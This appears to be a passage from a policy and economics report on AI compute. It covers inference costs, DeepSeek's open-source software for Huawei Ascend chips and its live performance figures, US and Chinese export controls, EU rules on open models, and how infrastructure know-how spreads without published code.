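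Faster engines do not seem to have lowered the list prices of existing models by much. Zhu found that these prices fell by only about 7% a year, in a period when new software sometimes doubled a chip's output within months. Discounts may hide some of the decline, and hosts may use the extra speed to answer faster. Nearly all of the fall in Zhu's price index came when new models went on sale, among them DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Some of those launch prices presumably reflect efficient engines, so the savings may reach users mainly when they switch models. Users who always want the strongest model pay more each year, because such models are larger and reason at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running them rises three- to 18-fold a year.

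According to Patel and colleagues, the closed labs OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all also separate prefill from decode and spread experts over many chips. As with training frameworks, public code probably saves these labs less than it saves a smaller company.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that falling costs make open models threaten closed labs less, because the closed labs' own models are getting cheaper at every level of ability. This was less true in November 2025, when Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value on the science test at low and medium cost, and closed models led only at the highest scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's price suggests that closed labs have since become more competitive among cheaper models.

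Labs have another reason to care about inference costs if AI does more of their research. In Tadepalli's model, making AI more efficient has the same effect as adding automated researchers, because the same chips can do more research.

When people run open weights on their own hardware, no company watches for misuse. A lone user saves less with large-scale engines than the reported costs suggest. SGLang's cost of $0.20 per million tokens required 72 decode chips, each working on 256 answers at once, or more than 18,000 in total. Someone with one conversation can't fill such a batch and would pay far more per token. An operation that runs thousands of agents in parallel, such as a large fraud or hacking campaign, could get the saving if it can rent the chips. At $2 an hour each, the 96 chips in SGLang's test cost about $4,600 a day.

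Small models matter more to individuals. If Epoch's finding about consumer chips still holds, about a year after an ability first appears in a closed frontier model, people will be able to run a model with that ability on a home computer. The model's developer can't see how people use it there or cut off their access.

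## Whether open efficiency software makes up for restricted chips

Chinese labs have a particular reason to want efficient software, because the US government restricts which chips Nvidia and other companies may sell them. If published code makes up for the chips they cannot buy, the restrictions achieve less than the government intends.

### How the controls shaped DeepSeek's software

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips that combined very fast arithmetic with links of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within that limit. It does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but it exchanges data with other chips in the same machine at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, counting both directions. In October 2023 the US dropped the link-speed test and limited arithmetic speed instead, which ruled out the H800. The controls also cover advanced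 chip-making machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that most leading AI chips need.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and adapted its software to the slower links by avoiding tensor parallelism and using DualPipe and DeepEP. Export controls were only partly responsible for the slow links. The slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster ran between machines, and typical H100 clusters of the time had the same kind of network. The links inside each machine, which the controls did reduce, were still fast enough for the exchange between experts. Most of DeepSeek's communication software is therefore just as useful on unrestricted chips. SGLang's developers, for example, ran it on H100s.

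### Making Huawei's chips usable

Getting more out of Nvidia chips doesn't help a lab that can't obtain any. Such a lab can use Chinese chips instead, mainly Huawei's Ascend series, but their software has been a serious obstacle.

CANN is Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. It dates from 2018 and contains the compilers, kernels and communication software that a program needs to run on an Ascend chip. Epoch AI, in a report on Huawei's plans, calls it far less mature than CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. In another analysis, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips in general as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

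A kernel written for an Nvidia chip won't run on an Ascend chip, because the two have different instructions and memory layouts. In Huawei's low-level language, Ascend C, programmers have to manage many of these details themselves, while TileLang, a higher-level language, hides them.

In TileLang, the programmer describes a calculation in terms of tiles, which are small blocks of a matrix. To multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, for example, a kernel might use 128-by-128 tiles. For each tile of the result, it copies 32 pairs of input tiles into fast memory one pair at a time, multiplies each pair and adds up the products. The programmer writes that sequence, and the compiler chooses the chip's instructions and schedules the copying so that the arithmetic units are rarely idle. A lab that changes chips can then keep much of a kernel's logic, although the kernel may need different tile sizes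 to run fast.

DeepSeek was already using TileLang in September 2025, when it released its experimental model V3.2-Exp. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's CANN team immediately published instructions for running the model, and that two other Chinese chip makers, Cambricon and Hygon, also adapted their software. According to 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek says it tested the approach on Nvidia chips first and that TileLang now accounts for most of the kernels used to train its V4 models.

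钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports that DeepSeek's public code for Ascend uses an automatically generated kernel in place of a hand-written routine that the company uses internally. The generated kernel is 5–10% slower, which slows the whole system by at most 5%. Most companies would gladly accept that to avoid writing Ascend C.

### Three releases in 2026

DeepSeek published its software for Huawei's Ascend chips in three steps. On 30 September it released an Ascend version of TileLang and five libraries: DeepGEMM; DeepEP; FlashMLA; TileKernels, a set of general-purpose kernels; and DeepSelect, which selects data. 龙 quotes DeepSeek as saying that each component matches one it had already published for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also thanked Huawei's engineers, who had worked with it on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips.

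*DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that by the end of November, after further improvements, FlashMLA used 98.5% of the Ascend chip's arithmetic speed in prefill and 86.1% in decode. DeepEP reached 90–95% of the physical limit when it moved data among 8 to 32 chips. These figures are for single operations under favourable conditions, and a complete service runs well below them.

DeepSeek released its inference engine, DeepInfer, on 20 October. It ran on both Nvidia and Huawei chips from the start, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

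The production code for Ascend 950 chips came out on 1 December. It includes faster kernels, better memory management and asynchronous scheduling, in which the server's CPU prepares the next batch of requests while the AI chip processes the current one. In Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute says DeepSeek is still withholding its code for cache management, load balancing and coordinating the separate groups of machines that handle prefill and decode.

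Ascend owners could already run DeepSeek's models with other open software. For example, vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.1* gives detailed settings for doing so. The December release adds code that DeepSeek has tuned while serving very many users.

### DeepSeek's live figures

DeepSeek published measurements from two hours of traffic to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which it served using the December code on machines with Ascend 950DT chips. It posted the main Ascend figures on its official WeChat account, along with a table comparing them to those of an unnamed competitor's chip. 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026) reports both sets of figures.

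| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one request | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip-hour | 118 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

The competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. 赵 points out that DeepSeek's repository lists only Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the Ascend 950 as supported hardware. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) says DeepSeek took the competitor's figures from public benchmark data. If so, the table compares results from a live service with results from a test, and the two chips may not have handled similar requests.

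According to 财新's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026), the revenue figure is calculated from DeepSeek's off-peak prices, assuming the chips are 80% busy. It excludes the cost of the chips.

大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, calculates that the Ascend chip is the better buy if its total cost is below 37% of the competitor's. It may cost more than that, since Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a later version of the B200. At those prices, the competitor's chip would earn about a third more per dollar spent.

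A Chinese lab that can't buy the Nvidia chip only needs to know whether the Ascend chip earns back its cost. At about seven yuan to the dollar, revenue of 118 yuan an hour would add up to $20,000 in roughly 50 days. That leaves plenty of room for networking and electricity costs and for hours with little demand.

### How much of this is caching

The figures depend heavily on DeepSeek's cache, which is the main reason the wait for the first token is short. Requests averaged 98,440 input tokens, and 97.2% of all input tokens were already in the cache, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens for a typical request. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the prefill speed as 26,030 new tokens a second per chip. At that rate, 2,800 tokens take about a tenth of a second. Without the cache, the whole prompt would take 3.8 seconds.

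Caching also adds revenue. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. At full load, a prefill chip processes 94 million new tokens an hour, which bring in 94 yuan. In the same hour, requests reuse 3.25 billion cached tokens, which bring in another 65 yuan. Without the cache, DeepSeek would need about 36 times as many prefill chips for the same traffic.

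The public code lacks DeepSeek's cache manager. Another company running the code on the same chips could therefore fall far short of DeepSeek's results unless it had its own good cache system and users whose requests repeat as much.

### How the gap changes with load

DeepSeek's repository also contains charts of decode speed on both chips under the same settings. 钛媒体 published approximate values that its contributor read from the charts by eye.

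| Simultaneous requests per chip | Ascend 950 (tokens a second) | B200 (tokens a second) | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The Ascend chip is rated at about 18% of the B200's 8-bit arithmetic speed and half its memory speed. With eight requests, it nearly matches the B200, probably because both chips spend much of their time on delays that don't depend on how powerful they are, such as sending messages between chips. Good software can reduce those delays. As the number of requests grows, the B200's faster memory and arithmetic matter more.

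The Ascend chip compares best with the B200 at eight simultaneous requests, but a commercial service can't run it that way because it produces less than a third as many tokens as it does with 64. DeepSeek didn't say how many requests its chips handle at once. The article's estimate, based on the reported speed of 138 tokens a second, is about 64. At that load, the Ascend chip would produce a little under half as many tokens as the B200.

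Software has brought the chip much closer to the B200 than one would expect from its arithmetic speed. A gap remains, and it widens as a company tries to get more out of each chip.

### What the figures leave open about training

Inference suits Huawei's hardware better than training does. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's 950DT offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but less than a third as much arithmetic. Decode depends mostly on memory speed, while training requires heavy arithmetic and constant exchange of updates among all the chips in the cluster. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs in inference but eight to ten in training.

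Post-training is an intermediate case because in reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time generating answers, which is inference, and comparatively little updating weights. Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham concludes that these chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's user traffic and much of its post-training.

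The older Ascend 910C can do some of this work too, but it doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses to train its models. DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit integers. The converted models are adequate for generating answers, but a lab that generates answers on one kind of chip and updates the weights on another risks a larger training-inference mismatch.

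Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. Cunningham notes that Huawei's announcement didn't specify which stage. Even if DeepSeek did all of V4's post-training on Ascend chips, that wouldn't show that it could do the pretraining there, where the R2 attempt failed.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has provided stronger evidence. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion tokens using more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token, so training would have taken about 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as Marin 535B-A23B needed. Meituan reported no rollbacks to earlier checkpoints.

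Meituan didn't name the chips, but it said they had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham thinks they were probably similar to the even older Ascend 910B, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Chinese hardware can therefore support a very large pretraining run. But LongCat performs about as well on benchmarks as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, well behind the leading models. Meituan also hasn't disclosed its utilisation or how much time it lost to failures.

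Cunningham estimates that pretraining a stronger model, such as one like Kimi K3, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146, and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The lab would have to reserve the cluster for many months because it would also need it for experiments.

DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. This removes one obstacle, but a training run also needs a framework, which DeepSeek keeps private, and engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together. 赵 cites several sources who say DeepSeek will train its next-generation models on Huawei's next-generation chips. If DeepSeek succeeds, that will be much better evidence than any inference figures.

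### Which side gains more

Supporters of DeepSeek's releases argue that they reduce China's dependence on Nvidia. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presents the releases as the end of a long disadvantage. Developers had tuned most inference software for CUDA, so anyone who wanted to use Ascend chips had to adapt it at their own expense. DeepSeek has now done much of that work for everyone.

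Zhong Xinlong argues in Science and Technology Daily that if companies move inference to Chinese chips, they can use their scarce Nvidia chips to develop new models. Liang estimates that DeepSeek's Huawei allocation could free up to 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is about twice the number of H800s DeepSeek used to train V3, and each of the freed chips is considerably faster than an H800. Inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips can therefore contribute to training even if no one trains models on those chips.

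The opposing argument is that efficiency helps labs with more chips at least as much, because a gain that everyone shares leaves the ratio between two labs' effective compute unchanged. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether labs with little compute can overcome a tenfold disadvantage. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

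Epoch AI considers three ways that labs with less compute could catch up. They could invent better methods faster than their rivals, but richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. They could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too, for example by reading DeepSeek's papers. They could also train on answers from the leaders' models, which Epoch AI thinks might make their compute go several times further. It concludes that these approaches probably don't close a tenfold gap, although a major breakthrough could change that.

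Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Any savings from sharing results, which Lambert describes, have evidently not made experiments a minor expense.

Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek's work has helped American companies. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. According to Lee's account in 凤凰网科技, the engineers suggested design changes to address a bottleneck in how Nvidia's chips moved data. If Nvidia followed the advice, the companies that can buy its newest chips benefited most.

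Open infrastructure code doesn't help both sides equally, though. Leading American labs gain less than smaller labs from free libraries for Nvidia chips, and they gain almost nothing from software for Ascend chips, which they don't use. DeepSeek's 2026 releases therefore favour Chinese companies much more clearly than its 2025 releases did. How much they help depends on how many Ascend chips there are.

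### How many chips the software can improve

Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. In the full report, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

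These totals don't account for utilisation, which better software could raise. If owners of Ascend chips reached 20% utilisation and owners of Nvidia chips reached 50%, Huawei's chips would supply about 1.5% as much useful compute as Nvidia's. Software that closed the gap completely would raise that to 3.8%. This would be a large improvement for Ascend owners, but it would hardly change the balance between the two countries.

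The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many more chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the 2024 controls, but Epoch AI expects them to use up that supply in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The 950DT, the chip in DeepSeek's figures, needs HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 in 2026. The shortage has already affected DeepSeek, which warned when it released V4 in April that its capacity would be limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei expected to supply more of its new chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

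Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other public information to estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which makes it one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put that at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. If new software made Horinger's chips 2.5 times as productive and Colossus 2 gained nothing, Horinger would still have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

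DeepSeek's December code may not help Horinger much for now. Epoch AI believes the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, but the code is for the Ascend 950. Huawei plans to install 950s in a building that Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028.

In absolute terms, however, Horinger is very large. Its chips could in theory perform about 8 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second. At 20% utilisation, they would need about two and a half days to repeat V3's training and about 72 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. At 50%, the larger run would take 29 days. But the site consists of several buildings and serves many customers, so nobody is likely to use all of it for one model. Both sides of the dispute can be right, because efficient software can help a Chinese lab reach a given level of ability sooner even if it does little to help that lab overtake rivals with many more chips.

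Access to foreign hardware probably matters more than either. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud services in 2026 is equivalent to a million H100s, more than Huawei's output that year, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. So before the latest restrictions, a Chinese lab could often get more from code for rented Nvidia chips than from code for Huawei's Ascend chips.

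According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and the American labs moved in November 2026 to block chip smuggling, chip rentals abroad and the use of American models' answers as training data. If these efforts succeed, Chinese labs would depend much more on Ascend chips and the software for them.

Allowing sales of restricted chips to China would also outweigh any software release. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls on Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

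In the longer term, the releases could also affect the hardware. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's strength in software to feedback from leading labs, whose engineers push the chips to their limits and find weak points. Nvidia uses this feedback to improve both its software and its next chips. DeepSeek and Huawei have begun to work together in this way, and because DeepSeek publishes the results, other Chinese labs can contribute. Epoch AI thinks this could make CANN competitive and help Huawei improve faster than its specifications suggest. It still expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030, because Huawei's manufacturers can't get the machines needed to make denser chips.

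## Whether publication can be restricted and whether that would slow anyone

A government that objects to these effects could try to stop companies from publishing their code, though American, Chinese and European law currently leave companies largely free to do so. A ban would also delay a rival only until the rival obtained the same know-how another way.

### American law on published code

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern American exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and include the chip controls. They don't apply to most published code. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A public repository under the MIT or Apache licence qualifies because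 both licences let anyone pass the code on.

Section 734.8 of the regulations also excludes software that results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. A university group that plans to publish a training framework can therefore usually share it with colleagues abroad before it is finished.

These exclusions matter most for foreign companies on the US Entity List, many of which can receive items covered by the regulations only if the supplier has a licence. The Commerce Department added the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025. Later that year, Z.ai released GLM-4.5, which it had trained using a reinforcement learning framework built on Nvidia's Megatron. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell Z.ai a private version of Megatron, but Z.ai could freely download the public version.

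Section 734.7 has two exceptions, which suggest how the government might restrict AI code. Some published encryption software remains subject to export controls, as do files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department could try to add a third exception for software that trains models on very large clusters. The rule would probably face a constitutional challenge, because in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. The ruling doesn't forbid every restriction, but the government would have to justify this one in court.

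Few recent proposals have concerned the publication of infrastructure code. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models only. Four months later the department announced that it would rescind the framework. Also in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban on exporting AI technology to China, but Congress did not pass it that year. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source AI. As of 13 August 2026, section 734.7 had last been amended in April 2024.

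### China's draft of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final version, companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies.

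According to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. Separate rules prohibit or restrict the export of models trained on sensitive Chinese data.

The items on computing clusters are closer to infrastructure code. For clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips, they cover fast links between chips, communication scheduling, methods for combining different kinds of chip, and fault tolerance in distributed training. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a foreign customer the source code of the system that manages such a cluster.

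Publishing the same code would be much easier. According to Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which companies would receive almost as soon as they applied. The table shows how the draft treats different ways of making restricted technology available abroad.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
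| Keeps offering code that is already public | No control |
| Releases new code as open source | Automatic licence |
| Lets foreigners use a model through an app or programming interface | No control |
| Runs a model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs a model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells a large cluster's management code to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

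A company could therefore publish fault-tolerance software more easily than it could sell it to one customer. This makes sense if the ministries mainly want to keep foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese companies' private know-how while still benefiting from the popularity of Chinese open-source software, but less sense if they want to prevent the technology from spreading.

An automatic licence still gives the government advance notice and a procedure it could tighten later. So far, the interim rules haven't stopped DeepSeek, which released its inference engine four days after the announcement and its production code for Ascend chips on 1 December. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. Neither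 company immediately answered Reuters' questions about this, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

The ministries also expect the value of secrecy to decline. The ministry's spokesperson promised journalists that it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to the answers reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

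### The European exemption for open models

The European Union doesn't ban the publication of training code, and its AI Act gives developers some incentive to release general-purpose models openly. Article 53 exempts them from some paperwork if they use a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

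Training code isn't on that list, so a developer can qualify with a release that the Open Source Initiative wouldn't accept as open-source AI. The developer still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and has to publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption frees developers of open models from describing their training methods and main design choices in a file that regulators can request. Developers of closed models must do this, so regulators may learn less about how open-weight models were trained than about how closed ones were.

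Models that pose "systemic risk" don't get the exemption. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, Apertus 70B and Marin 535B-A23B are below that level, but Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is roughly at it.

A company that publishes only a training framework or communication library isn't supplying a general-purpose model, so these duties don't apply. The Act therefore gives developers a small reason to publish weights but almost no reason to publish or withhold infrastructure code.

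### How know-how travels without code

If a government banned the publication of training software, developers elsewhere could still learn the methods from papers or from people who change jobs, work them out themselves, or steal them.

Papers often contain enough detail for a good team to write its own version of the code. SGLang's developers rebuilt DeepSeek's inference system within about two months of reading a description of it, although they also had some of DeepSeek's libraries. Chinese hardware companies have to write their own versions even when code is public, because code for Nvidia's equipment won't run on theirs.

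*攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地* (李, 2026) describes how the Chinese computer maker Sugon implemented IBGDA, an Nvidia technique, on its own network equipment. IBGDA lets AI chips manage network transfers without the CPU, much as Tencent's version of DeepEP does. This saves the most time when chips exchange many small messages, as in mixture-of-experts models. Sugon also adapted DeepEP to its implementation and reports that it tested the system on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The article reads like a promotion and relies on the company's measurements, but it shows that a firm can implement a published idea on different hardware.

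Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them that they may never have written down. Several of the researchers behind GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and by December Anthropic had described its own 52-billion-parameter language model. The founders couldn't take OpenAI's code, but they already knew how to organise a large training run and which results to expect. California law makes such moves easy because it voids most agreements that forbid employees from joining or starting a competitor.

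Governments can try to control people's work as well as software. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. It has no equally broad rule for training AI models. China intervened in the sale of Manus, a start-up that had developed an AI agent there. According to 荣, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, which stopped the change of ownership but could not remove the engineers' knowledge. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent.

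**Independent rediscovery** can be quick once people know that something works. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning but kept the details private. Four months later, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published reports on their own reasoning models in the same week. Both had rewarded a model mainly for reaching correct answers, and both knew from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning could work. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model, R1, may not have been a fully independent rediscovery.

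Pipeline-parallel training is an older example in infrastructure. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon described PipeDream, a system for it, in June 2018, and Google's GPipe followed in November. Several groups needed to train models too large for one chip, and dividing the layers among chips was a natural thing to try.

**Theft** is documented too. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to the US indictment, Ding founded a start-up in China during the same period and circulated a document about Google's 10,000-chip computing platform, which included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors didn't need to show that anyone had trained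 a model with the files, so the case is better evidence that this know-how is in demand than that stealing it helps anyone train models.

### Agents that write large systems

AI agents have made it much cheaper to write a substitute for code that someone else withholds. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to the language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025.)

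*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a similar project. GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a team a year or two. AI usage cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

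Neither project involved training software. Both were also ports of working programs, so the agent could read how the original solved each problem and check whether the new version behaved the same way. A lab trying to rebuild a rival's private framework, knowing only that it is fast, couldn't do either.

Most infrastructure code, however, already has a public predecessor. An AI agent can study Megatron, DeepEP or vLLM and adapt it to another chip or model design, so public code has become more useful to people who can't run it as it stands. Withholding the next version has also become less effective, because agents can start from the last public version and a paper about the improvements.

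Agents have already built a training library from scratch, though only a basic one. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from Nvidia, describes a library in the style of PyTorch with its own memory management and automatic calculation of gradients. Agents wrote and tested the code, and people gave general direction without reviewing each change. The library trained three small models. The paper also describes a "Frankenstein" effect, in which individually correct parts performed poorly together. Agents have improved a lot since then, but this kind of fault is especially damaging in training software, where one slow part can hold up every chip.

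Google has used an agent to improve software for its own large training runs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had made one important matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which shortened the training of Gemini by 1%. If a kernel takes up a share s of the training time, making it 23% faster saves

s × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 × s

A 1% saving therefore implies that the kernel took up about 5% of the time. To make training twice as fast, an agent would have to improve many parts of the system, including communication between chips.

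### What an agent can't test

Agents still can't supply the experience of running code on a cluster that their users don't have. An agent improves code by running it and measuring the result. Testing a kernel takes one chip and often only seconds. To find out how a communication library behaves when one of 10,000 chips returns wrong numbers, the agent needs something close to 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, each hour of that testing costs $20,000, and some faults appear only after days.

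Operators treat this experience as an achievement in itself. Xinhua describes a China Mobile computing centre near Hohhot that has about 20,000 AI chips and reports a longest uninterrupted training run of 22 days. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a job on 20,000 chips would stop every two to three hours, so 22 days without a failure would be practically impossible. The centre was probably counting a job that used only some of the chips, or one that carried on after failures. Either way, a reader would learn little from the figure about how to match it.

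This limitation protects the leading developers from newcomers much more than from their main rivals. ByteDance, for example, already has clusters of thousands of chips and records of hundreds of failures. A company with that much hardware can let agents read its logs, suggest changes and test them at full scale, so it will gain the experience whether or not anyone publishes code.

### How much delay withholding could buy

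The delay depends on how much the software helps and how long a rival needs to replace it. Suppose it makes training g times as efficient. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as the estimates that RAND cites imply, a developer without the software falls behind by

12 × ln g / ln 15 months

For software that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, the rival's lag is 1.8 months. If the rival takes six months to write its own version, the lag lasts those six months, and the rival can then catch up. If agents reduce the work to one month, the lag lasts only one month. Any models the rival trained during that time would be somewhat weaker or more expensive, but it would have no lasting disadvantage.

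Restricting publication would hardly slow leading American labs, because they have their own frameworks. Large Chinese labs would probably lose a few weeks to a few months per major release. They have capable engineers and agents, and can use one another's public code. An American ban wouldn't cover DeepSeek's libraries. Only China could restrict those, and its draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases.

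A ban on publishing this code would most delay organisations that have chips but few people who have run large training jobs, such as a national computing centre or a new cloud company. Before coding agents became good, a team such as the Swiss developers of Apertus might have needed a year or more to write its own framework if there had been no public one like Megatron. Now it might need several months. It would then have to learn how to run the cluster. A ban would be most effective against a hostile government in this position, but it would also hold back universities and public projects, whose models have so far been well behind the frontier.

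A temporary delay would avoid much of this harm. If capable rivals can replace a piece of software in six months, keeping it secret longer does little to slow them, while researchers who can't write their own version still lack it. A lab worried about its lead could publish new training software six months late, much as OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for some months. It could keep its records of failures and failed experiments private for longer, since rivals can't easily reconstruct those from a paper or with an agent.
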